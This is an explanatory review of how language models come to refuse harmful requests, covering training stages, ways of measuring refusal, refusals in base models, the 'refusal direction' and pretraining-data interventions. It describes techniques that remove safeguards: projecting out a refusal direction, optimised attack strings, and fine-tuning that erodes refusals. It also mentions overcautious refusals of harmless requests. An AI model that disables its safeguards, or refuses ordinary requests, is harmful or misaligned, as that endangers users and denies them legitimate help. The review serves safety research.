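# Where a language model's refusals come from: pretraining, instruction tuning and refusal examples

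## Refusal, the stages of training, and how to test where a behaviour comes from

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Someone who asks a chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude for a racist tweet will usually get an apology and a statement that it cannot help. Developers put a lot of work into getting models to refuse requests that could lead to harm without also refusing harmless requests that look alarming.

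A chat model learns to refuse during training rather than following a hand-written rule. The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that training adjusts, and its response to a harmful request depends on the text and rewards it was trained on. Refusal may come from internet text, where people often turn each other down. It may come with the general habit of answering like an assistant. Or it may require explicit examples of harmful requests and refusals, or later training that favours some responses over others. Knowing the source helps developers decide what data to collect and what to leave out, and judge how easily further training might undo the behaviour.

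### From web text to assistant

Most companies keep their training data secret, so the clearest view of the training stages comes from two open projects at the Allen Institute for AI. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives a full recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides the data and checkpoints for every stage, including pretraining.

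Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. A typical text is a thread from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as a question about a broken script followed by replies. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens at this stage. The result is a base model, which continues text and doesn't consistently respond as an assistant would, though some base models occasionally refuse requests. Ettinger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data, into which they deliberately mixed instructions and written-out reasoning. A recent base model may therefore already have been trained on assistant-style dialogue, which makes it harder to say that a behaviour comes "from pretraining".

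Everything after the base model is post-training, and it usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT): training on requests paired with the responses the model should give. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, illustrate it with a user who wants help planning three days in Paris and a reply that offers an itinerary. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, covers the tokens of the reply only:

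$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{l} \delta_i \, \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $t_i$ is the $i$-th of the example's $l$ tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token, given all the tokens before it. The switch $\delta_i$ is 1 for tokens of the response and 0 for tokens of the request, so the model receives the request as input but isn't trained to produce it. If a request for a pipe bomb replaces the Paris trip, and "I can't help with that" replaces the itinerary, training with the same formula makes a refusal more likely after that request. The formula has no term specific to safety.

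Such refusal examples are a small part of the fine-tuning data. Of the 939,344 prompts in the Tülu 3 SFT mix, 110,983 (about 12%) are in the safety and non-compliance category. Some of these are contrastive examples, which pair a harmless request that looks harmful with a helpful answer.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) often comes next. Its data are pairs of responses to one prompt, with a human or a model having picked the better. For a prompt about photosynthesis, the pair might be a clear explanation and a rambling one; for a harmful prompt, a refusal and a compliant answer. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, give the standard loss:

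$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y^+) - r(y^-)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The prompt is $x$, the preferred response is $y^+$ and the rejected response is $y^-$. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of it from the end of SFT. The log-ratio $r(y)$ measures how much more likely the response $y$ has become since then. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. Only the difference between the two log-ratios enters the loss, so the loss can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-ratio falls further.

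In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own responses and a score tells it how good they were. The score may come from a reward model, a second network that has learned people's preferences, or from a simple check. Lambert and colleagues used checks. Given a grade-school maths problem, the model earns 10 points if its final number matches the answer and nothing otherwise, and training maximises

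$$\mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $v$ is the score and the KL term charges the model for drifting away from its starting point. Their roughly 30,000 RL prompts cover mathematics and the following of exact formatting instructions, with no safety data at all. If refusals change during such a stage, they change as a side effect. The order of stages is not a law of nature either: Ettinger and colleagues also ran RL directly on the base model.

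### Refusing, and merely failing to help

Harmlessness means not giving harmful help. A model can achieve it by refusing, by steering the conversation elsewhere, or by being too incompetent to help. The last possibility can mislead anyone studying small or partly trained models.

Common definitions of refusal make it easy to mistake an incoherent reply for one. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) counts a response as "fulfillment" if it contains substantial content that helps with the unsafe request, and as a refusal otherwise. This is sensible for polished chat models, but it also counts gibberish as a refusal, so a model that can only produce gibberish gets a perfect score.

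In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) report that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model had an unsafe rate of 39.0% on this same test, meaning that 39.0% of its answers were judged to give harmful help. The other 61% covers every answer that gave no harmful help, whether the model refused or went off topic, so the unsafe rate alone doesn't show how often it refused. The paper also reports how often a model produced a final answer at all, because a missing answer is not a successful refusal.

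A response can also contain a refusal and still provide the harmful content. It can open with "I'm sorry, I cannot help with this" and then help, which Xie and colleagues count as fulfilment. A reasoning model can work out the harmful answer in its visible reasoning and decline at the end.

The cleanest remedy is to label the properties separately. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), human raters marked whether each response meaningfully helped with the harmful request, whether it refused, and whether it was coherent. Of the 67 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, both raters found 4 incoherent. Incoherence was a minor problem there, but most experiments in this field do not check for it.

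### Counting refusals

For a set $B$ of harmful requests, the refusal rate is a plain fraction:

$$R = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} \mathbf{1}\{\text{the model refuses } x\}$$

The hard part is setting the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$, which is 1 when the model has refused and 0 when it has not. A simple method is to search for phrases. Lu and colleagues look for ten patterns, such as "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", in the first 300 characters of the response. The method goes back to 2023 and is still used. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports it alongside a harmfulness score from a judge. The method makes obvious errors, such as counting an apology followed by a recipe as a refusal, or counting a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla as compliance with a request for fake news.

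The alternative is a judge model, a second language model that classifies the response, usually after reading the request as well. Judges can also misclassify responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight common evaluators the same 1,040 responses, which two Llama chat models had produced under an attack that appends a machine-optimised string to each harmful request. The measured rate of successful attacks ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. One classifier rated the older model as more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9% for the newer one, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's moderation tool rated the newer model as more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A human annotator found hardly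 any difference between the models, but because there was only one annotator, those labels are only a reference point.

The eight evaluators disagreed on only 112 of the responses. They all rejected 918 and all accepted 10. When Wan and colleagues switched to an attack that disables refusal almost entirely, the score rose by at least 58 points under every evaluator. Large effects therefore appear whichever evaluator is used, but a gap of two or three points may depend on that choice.

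Four test sets turn up again and again.

| Test set | Contents | Worth knowing |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 520 harmful requests | All are blunt commands, an easy case for a model that has learned to refuse |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, weapons, harassment and copyright | Researchers use different subsets, for instance 321 prompts, or 300 with copyright left out |
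| SORRY-Bench | 440 harmful or contested requests, ten in each of 44 categories | Includes requests, such as legal advice, that many developers allow |
| XSTest | 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that resemble them | The safe half catches false refusals |

Refusal rates from different papers are not directly comparable, partly because the papers use different prompts, and some prompts labelled "harmful" are not. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that one published set included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

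Sampling matters even more. If a model complies with a request one time in a hundred, a researcher who draws 392 responses and counts the attack as successful if any of them complies will record a success with 98% probability. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of a best-of-392 rate with a single-response rate. They also sampled Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times per request at a high randomness setting, without any attack, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of requests. The published single-response figure for the same prompts was 31%.

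Then there are the judge's mistakes. If the true rate of harmful answers is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers the judge catches and FPR the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. Take two models that both give harmful help half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of each model's responses. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% for one model, the measured rate is 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the other, the rate is 60%. The models are equally safe and the table shows a gap of 14 points. Something like this does happen. A test of ten attacks on 25 models, in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025), showed two popular judges disagreeing by amounts that varied with the model and the attack.

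Differences within one experiment are more trustworthy because the prompts and the detector stay the same, but it is still worth checking that the detector is equally accurate on both models. Lu and colleagues checked this and found that their phrase list agreed with a judge model on 97% to 99% of responses. The rate at which it wrongly flagged responses as refusals differed by less than a percentage point between the two models that mattered most.

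### Four ways to look for a source

A data ablation tests where a behaviour comes from by removing some of the training data, retraining the model and measuring what changes. When Lambert and colleagues left the safety datasets out of SFT for their 8-billion-parameter model, its average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills barely moved. Those datasets therefore contributed something that the rest of the training did not. The remaining 74.7 did not necessarily come from pretraining, because the reduced mix still contained 100,000 conversations between real users and GPT-4, including any refusals GPT-4 had given, and two of the six tests also give credit for answering harmless requests. Ablation can also mislead when either of two sources would be enough alone, because removing just one changes nothing and can wrongly suggest that neither matters.

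The opposite approach is to add data in growing amounts. A researcher starts with no refusal examples, adds a hundred, then a thousand, and plots the refusal rate, preferably next to the rate of false refusals, which tends to climb as well. The curve shows how much data is enough, but not why. A steep curve, where a hundred examples suffice, could mean that refusing is easy to learn, or that pretraining had already put the behaviour in place and the examples only brought it out.

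Testing whether a behaviour comes from pretraining requires changing the pretraining and holding the rest of the training fixed. Lu and colleagues split a partly trained model with a billion parameters into six branches. Each branch trained on 500 million tokens from a different source, including ordinary web text, mathematics and discussions of unsafe requests, and all six then went through identical SFT and DPO. Any difference between the branches beyond the variation between repeated runs must come from those 500 million tokens. A further pair of branches trained on the same two sources in opposite orders, which separates the effect of the text's content from the effect of its coming last.

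Of the four designs, this one is the strongest for questions about pretraining, but it takes the most compute. Studies that use it therefore mostly train small models and change only a small part of their data, here about 1% of what the model had already trained on. Branches that behave alike after SFT may behave differently after later training, so Lu and colleagues track refusal erosion, the refusal rate before a later training stage minus the rate after it.

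The most fine-grained approach is to try to trace a behaviour to single training examples. Training-data attribution estimates how a model's output would change if one example had been given more or less weight in training. The usual methods need one or two extra passes over the whole training set, which can take more computation than the fine-tuning itself, according to *Traceprop* (2026). That paper proposes collecting the same information during training.

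Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, applied the idea to refusal. They took 200 SFT pairs, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. For each pair, they simulated a single training step on a small Llama chat model and measured how it shifted a linear formula that predicts, from 75 features of the model's internal activity, how likely the model is to begin its reply with "I can't". The simulated step on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog shifted the formula towards predicting refusal of violent requests but also, oddly, towards predicting compliance with requests about copyright.

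The method's weakness is that it measures refusal behaviour only indirectly. It simulates one step rather than a full training run, and "I can't" covers about 88% of the model's refusals. The formula classified 69.6% of held-out prompts correctly, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common class. Habibi and colleagues did retrain without the pairs that looked misdirected, and accuracy on a test of 200 prompts rose from 79.5% to 84.0%, but they did not compare this with removing the same number of pairs at random. A more basic limit is that they started with a finished chat model that already refused 62.7% of harmful prompts, so the experiment traces changes in the model's refusals but does not show where they originally came from.

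Comparing released models takes little work, but it is a weaker test than any of these designs. Latif and colleagues found higher unsafe rates in Olmo 3's reasoning branch than in its ordinary chat branch, but they did not attribute the difference to reasoning, since the two branches also differ in data and objectives.

### Why "how much comes from X" has no single answer

Even perfect experiments would leave the problem of deciding how much each source contributes to a model's refusals. As an example with invented numbers, suppose refusals have two possible sources, refusals in the pretraining text and refusal examples in SFT, and that someone has trained a model on each of the four combinations, with and without each source.

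| Refusal rate (invented) | No refusal examples | With refusal examples |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining exposure | 5% | 80% |
| With pretraining exposure | 45% | 95% |

The contribution of the refusal examples depends on the order in which the sources are added. Added to a model with neither source, they raise the refusal rate from 5% to 80%, or 75 points. Added to a model that already has the pretraining exposure, they raise it from 45% to 95%, or 50 points. Pretraining exposure likewise adds 40 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes last. The sources overlap, in that either one alone would make the model refuse some of the same requests. Part of the overlap is a ceiling effect, since a model that refuses 80% of requests has only 20 points left to gain.

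One fair way to split the credit is to average each factor's contribution over both orders. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Refusal examples then get (75 + 50) / 2 = 62.5 points and pretraining gets (40 + 15) / 2 = 27.5. These add up to 90 points, the full difference between 5% and 95%.

If we credit each stage in the order it happened, pretraining gets 40 points and the refusal examples get the other 50. This split describes how the refusal rate rose during training, but it is a poor guide to decisions. For a developer who will use refusal examples anyway, filtering refusals out of the pretraining text would lower the rate by 15 points, not 40. Most real experiments fill in only two of the four cells. Removing the refusal examples from an ordinary model's training compares the two cells in the bottom row, but filling in the top row requires another pretraining run.

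## Refusals in models that have only been pretrained

A base model has had no post-training, so researchers can test what pretraining contributes by giving a base model harmful requests and counting the refusals. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Base LLMs refuse too* and found that base models refuse quite a lot. Until late 2024, many researchers had thought that they did not. Three months before the test was published, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had stated flatly in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that base models do not refuse harmful requests, since a base model that receives a question will often just produce another question.

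### How often base models refuse

Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, to three base models: Google's Gemma 2 9B, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. They gave the same requests to a chat version of each, using Vicuna for LLaMA 1. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", and they also looked through responses by hand. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models did not refuse indiscriminately.

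A base model needs some sign that the text is a conversation. Qwen's base model worked with its chat version's template, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the reply. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the request or produced nonsense with its chat version's template, so the researchers changed the speaker labels slightly. For LLaMA 1, they left out Vicuna's usual system message, an opening text that describes the assistant, because that description might itself have prompted refusals.

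Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and later measurements vary widely. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of 100 harmful requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the same model refused 47.5% of 200 requests from another test set, GuidedBench. The newest base model in that comparison, Qwen3.5 9B, refused almost all the requests.

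| Base model | Base version refuses | Chat version refuses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | 48% | 90% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 98% | *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 96% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Ministral | 29.5% | higher | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 97.5% | 100% | *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* |

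Some base models hardly refuse at all. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested the base version of OLMo 2 1B on 60 AdvBench requests and found that it refused few of them, while every later checkpoint refused nearly all. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) describes the base version of Falcon3 7B as a model that does not refuse.

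How often base models refuse harmful requests depends on the model and, judging by the two figures for Llama 3.1 8B, also seems to depend heavily on the test. It would be equally misleading to say that base models refuse about half of harmful requests or that they never refuse.

### Where a base model could have learned to refuse

The models may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers. After its release in November 2022, people posted many of its answers online, including refusals, and later web scrapes probably collected some of them. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 were both trained on text from after that date, and many of their refusals read like a chat model's.

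Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 to test whether these refusals come from ChatGPT output in the pretraining data. Meta collected all of the model's web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the remaining sources, such as books and code, make up less than a tenth of the mix. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike Vicuna's long, moralising ones.

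Pythia 12B is an even cleaner case because this open model trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 2020. A co-author of the post reported in the discussion under it that Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) searched the whole Pile, 383 billion tokens, for the phrase "as an AI language model" and found no occurrence. The phrase appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in Dolma, a later web collection, and about 2,664 times per billion in a set of SFT data. Šekrst was tracing how models describe themselves, so these figures count stock phrases rather than refusals. The search would miss a transcript in which ChatGPT says only "I'm sorry, I can't help with that."

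Leakage therefore can't be the whole explanation, because models from before ChatGPT also refuse. It may well explain why newer base models refuse in ChatGPT's style, and may also raise their refusal rates. Comparing LLaMA 1 with its successors can't show by how much, because the newer models also differ in ability and in other aspects of their training.

Developers may also have put assistant-style text into pretraining on purpose. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes a pretraining mix that included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and synthetic text written by earlier Qwen models. It also says that Alibaba had already used such instruction data for earlier Qwen models, presumably including Qwen 1.5. The Qwen 1.5 base model handled a chat template easily, which fits this idea, since a model trained only on ordinary web pages would have had little practice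 with one. Alibaba is not the only developer to do this, as Olmo 3's midtraining shows. A base model trained this way may refuse because its pretraining data included text very similar to refusal examples.

Filtering is a less obvious candidate because it removes text. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". This could increase refusals by removing replies that comply with dangerous requests. In an invented example, a corpus contains 100 replies to people who ask for a dangerous recipe, of which 60 give the recipe, 20 refuse and 20 change the subject. If a filter deletes 50 of the 60 recipes, refusals rise from 20% to 40% of the remaining replies without any being added. A model trained on the filtered text would then refuse more. The commenter who suggested filtering as the main cause became less confident after thinking about LLaMA 1, but still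 thought it plausible that filtering explains part of the difference in newer models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* suggests filtering and safety examples in pretraining as possible reasons for Qwen3.5's 97.5%, but tests neither.

The remaining explanation is that the models learned from ordinary human refusals. People often decline things online, usually for everyday reasons. One of the post's authors guessed that sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are common enough on the internet to account for much of the effect. In Šekrst's counts, "I don't have time" occurs about 226 times per billion tokens in the Pile, or nearly 87,000 times in all. Few of those will be answers to harmful requests, so the model would have to generalise from people declining favours to an assistant refusing to help with a crime. Pretraining often produces that sort of generalisation,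 and this is the most plausible explanation offered for Pythia and LLaMA 1, but nobody in the discussion tested it. The clean test would be to remove human refusals from the pretraining text and train again.

### The prompt matters enormously

Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests when the prompt only labelled one speaker "User" and the other "Assistant". It refused 100% when Vicuna's system message was added in front. That message introduces an artificial intelligence assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". It does not mention safety and contains no refusal for the model to imitate.

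Another commenter had a good explanation for why such a description might matter. A base model continues a text to suit its characters, and an assistant is more scrupulous than, say, a henchman. The system message would make it clearer who is about to speak, and a polite assistant would decline to help with a bombing. This is only a guess, because nobody has reported running the same requests with a henchman in the prompt.

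The method used to generate responses can exaggerate such shifts. Kissane and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most likely next token. The model therefore refuses a request every time if "I" is narrowly the most likely first token and leads to "I cannot", but never refuses if another opening is narrowly ahead. A small change in the prompt can flip the recorded answer for many requests at once, even though the underlying probabilities have barely moved. For this reason, Kissane and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact rates.

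Prompt format still matters after post-training. Šekrst asked a small OLMo 2 chat model the same questions with and without its chat template, and first-person AI language appeared in 33.8% of responses with the template and 5.2% without it. Those questions were about consciousness, but the same caution applies to refusals. A refusal rate describes a model together with a prompt, and base models have no standard prompt.

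### "Incompetent refusals"

Many of the refusals from LLaMA 1 and Pythia were what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent refusals, in which the model claims that it doesn't understand the request or can't carry it out. For example, a model asked for a plan to break into a bank's network might answer that it doesn't know anything about computers. This counts as a refusal because the model declines, but it may have nothing to do with the request being harmful.

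The 3% refusal rate on harmless requests suggests that the model doesn't plead ignorance at random, but it doesn't settle this worry, because the harmless requests may be easier. The post takes them from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset with tasks like listing five foods native to Mexico. Most people could do that but don't know how to break into a bank's network. A model that has learned from human writing might therefore plead ignorance more often after harmful requests just because they are harder or more specialised. To separate the effect of harmfulness from that of difficulty, researchers would need equally difficult harmless requests, such as a question about configuring the same bank's network.

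The worry is greatest for Pythia's 100% refusal rate on harmful requests. Without its refusal rate on harmless requests under the same system message, we can't tell whether the message made Pythia sensitive to harm or made it decline nearly everything.

Measured refusal rates also depend on the list of phrases used to detect refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* counts any response that opens with "I don't" as a refusal, including "I don't know how to do that". The list that Arditi and colleagues used lacks that phrase, so the same response would count as a non-refusal. The difference hardly matters for a polished chat model, but it could change the rate considerably for a base model that often produces such responses.

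Switching to a harmfulness score doesn't fix the comparison, as Latif and colleagues' unsafe rate for the OLMo 3 base model has already shown. Falcon3's base model has an unsafe rate of 73%, but *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* reports that much of that output is degenerate text rather than compliance.

### The refusal direction

Kissane and colleagues investigated whether a base model and a chat model refuse in the same way. Counting responses can't show this, so they used a method from Arditi and colleagues that works on the model's internal activity.

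At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation, 2,048 of them in the case of OLMo 2 1B. One can think of an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Arditi and colleagues ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, recorded the activation at a fixed position just after each request, and subtracted one average from the other:

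$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{a}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathbf{a}(x)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful requests, $N$ is the set of harmless ones, and $\mathbf{a}(x)$ is the activation for request $x$. $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector from the average activation for harmless requests to the average for harmful ones. Each combination of layer and position gives a different vector, so the researchers tested them on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They kept the one that controlled refusal best without disturbing the model's other behaviour, and called it the refusal direction.

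They then used it as a probe in two ways. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ to the activations at one layer moves a harmless request towards where the harmful ones lie. With this change a Gemma chat model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The reverse intervention projects the direction out, at every layer and every token:

$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{a} - (\hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{a})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

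where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is $\mathbf{r}$ scaled to length 1. In two dimensions, if $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is (1, 0) and the activation is (3, 4), the activation becomes (0, 4). Whatever it encoded along the first axis is gone and everything else is untouched. Projecting the direction out of Llama 3 8B Instruct cut its refusal rate from 95% to 1%, and the method worked on all 13 chat models in the study.

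The "refusal direction" is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, not on refused and answered ones. These groupings are nearly the same in a chat model, but they differ in a base model that refuses half of the harmful requests. There, the direction may represent "this is harmful" more than "decline this". Arditi and colleagues left open whether their directions represent refusal, harm, danger or nothing that has a simple name.

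They also compared the refusal directions of four chat models with the activations of the corresponding base models. Activations for harmful requests lined up with the direction and those for harmless requests did not, much as in the chat models. They concluded that fine-tuning repurposes something the base model already represents. If that something is harmfulness, a base model could recognise a harmful request and still answer it, and post-training would supply the link between recognising and refusing.

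### Does the direction carry over?

Kissane and colleagues also used 32 pairs of requests to compute one direction from each base model and one from its chat version, then added each direction separately to the base model's activations. With either direction added, the base models refused over 88% of harmful requests and began refusing harmless ones too. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, projecting the direction out removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. The researchers took this as evidence that chat training had strengthened an existing mechanism.

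LLaMA 1 behaved differently from the other two models. Adding a refusal direction still produced refusals, but they were often incompetent when the direction came from the base model. Projecting that direction out did not stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, removing its own direction stopped it from refusing, but removing LLaMA 1's did not. So for this pair, chat training seems to have created a new mechanism for refusal. One possible reason is that LLaMA 1's pretraining data contained no ChatGPT transcripts, but Kissane and colleagues do not insist on this explanation. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the request, and pretraining methods had changed by the time the other two were trained.

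*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* tested the opposite transfer, from base model to chat model, and its conclusion was less favorable to the idea of a shared mechanism. The table gives refusal rates for three chat models, with each intervention run using both the chat model's own direction and the base model's, separately.

| Chat model | Harmful requests, no change | Own direction removed | Base direction removed | Harmless requests, own direction added | Harmless requests, base direction added |
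|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 1% | 95% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 0% | 87% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 85% | 4% | 13% | 68% | 27% |

In Llama and Gemma, the base model's direction has almost no effect. The paper draws the same conclusion about Qwen, but its results there are more mixed. Removing the base model's direction lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing the chat model's direction did.

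The Gemma results from the two studies can be reconciled. The chat model's direction makes the base model refuse, so the base model's later layers must already be able to turn that signal into a refusal. The base model's direction fails in the chat model, which means that the chat model's refusals depend on a signal this direction mostly doesn't capture. Post-training could have added a new, more reliable trigger for a response the base model could already produce.

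Work on the open OLMo models supports the same conclusion. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the base and chat directions in OLMo 3 7B by their cosine, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. For unrelated directions with a similar spread, it is below 0.070 in 95% of cases, so the base and chat directions resemble each other slightly. The resemblance did not grow during the last stage of pretraining, when the cosine stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 checkpoints. A general rotation of the model's representations during fine-tuning can't account for the gap, although it would lower the cosine without building anything new. The directions that represent moral content turned by only about 40 degrees.

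In OLMo 2 1B, Labunets found a working refusal direction by the end of SFT and directions close to the final one at every later checkpoint. Removing the direction from the base model changed almost nothing, but the base model barely refuses anyway, so there was little refusal to remove. Neither study isolates which part of post-training caused the change, because the released checkpoints differ in both their data and methods.

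### More than one direction

Since then, the single direction has come to look like a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in chat models, including refusals of hate speech, of requests beyond the model's abilities and of requests that leave out necessary information. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect on how often a model refused requests, including harmless ones. The choice of direction instead affected how the model refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for more details.

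When Joad and colleagues projected out a direction computed from safety refusals, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. Refusals that mean "I can't do that" and those that mean "I won't do that" therefore seem to rely on partly separate components. This may explain the LLaMA 1 result. If its base model mostly refused by saying it was unable to help, projecting out a direction based on harm would leave many of those refusals in place, as happened. Kissane and colleagues had suggested something similar. However, Joad and colleagues studied only chat models, so someone would still have to repeat the experiment on a base model.

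In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), projecting out the refusal direction lowered refusals of harmful requests in a Command-R chat model and, more weakly, in Mistral and Llama models, but raised them in Qwen and Gemma models. Because removing the direction sometimes fails to stop refusals even in chat models that refuse dependably, the same failure in a base model is weak evidence about how that model refuses.

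The behavioural finding is better supported. Pretraining alone can produce refusals, even from text that predates ChatGPT, and Arditi and colleagues were wrong to rule that out. But a developer could not rely on these refusals, because they depend so much on how the prompt introduces the speaker. When a base model declines a harmful request, it may also give ignorance as the reason, where its chat version would cite the harm.

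## Changing the pretraining data to change later refusals

Since 2025, several research groups have changed part of a model's pretraining data, kept post-training the same or nearly the same, and compared how the resulting models respond to harmful requests.

### SafeLM

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and treated each one according to its score.

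A Llama model rewrote documents that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts but explaining the harm. A web page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were. The researchers turned the worst documents, which scored 4 or 5, into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. They often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations. They also had a model rewrite these dialogues as web-style "moral education" articles about why the behaviour is wrong.

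Finally, they scattered a special warning token through unsafe passages. A modified generation method called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and, at every step, drops the half that the model predicts are most likely to be followed by this token.

All versions then went through SFT on general conversations and two safety datasets that include refusal examples. The SFT data was identical except that the versions with warning tokens also got some tagged examples.

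The researchers measured the unsafe rate, which they call the attack success rate. Before SFT, they gave the base models the beginnings of harmful texts to complete. The unsafe rate was 44% with standard pretraining and 11% with safety pretraining. After SFT, both rates were near zero, according to the paper. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a harmless set of grade-school maths problems. The standard model's unsafe rate rose to 38.8%, while SafeLM's was 8.4%. But the paper also says the standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, which would mean it started closer to 10% than to zero.

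To find out which changes mattered, Maini and colleagues added them step by step and repeated the GSM8K test.

| Pretraining data | Unsafe rate after GSM8K fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unaltered data | 38.8% |
| Only documents with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| + rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| + moral education | 20.0% |
| + warning tokens | about 8% |

Training on only the safest documents made the results worse. The researchers think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Each kind of added text then helped. The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, but in its figures rewriting removed 10.2 points, refusal dialogues 8.5 and moral education 5.1. These numbers might have been different if the steps had been in another order, since the sources may overlap.

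The refusal dialogues unsurprisingly help, since they are refusal examples that the model sees early. The rewritten text is more interesting because it mostly explains harm without showing anyone refuse a request. The last step is the hardest to attribute to the data, because Maini and colleagues designed the warning tokens for use with SafeBeam, which also changes how the model generates text. However, adding the tokens only during SFT left the unsafe rate at about 30%, so putting them in the pretraining data did matter.

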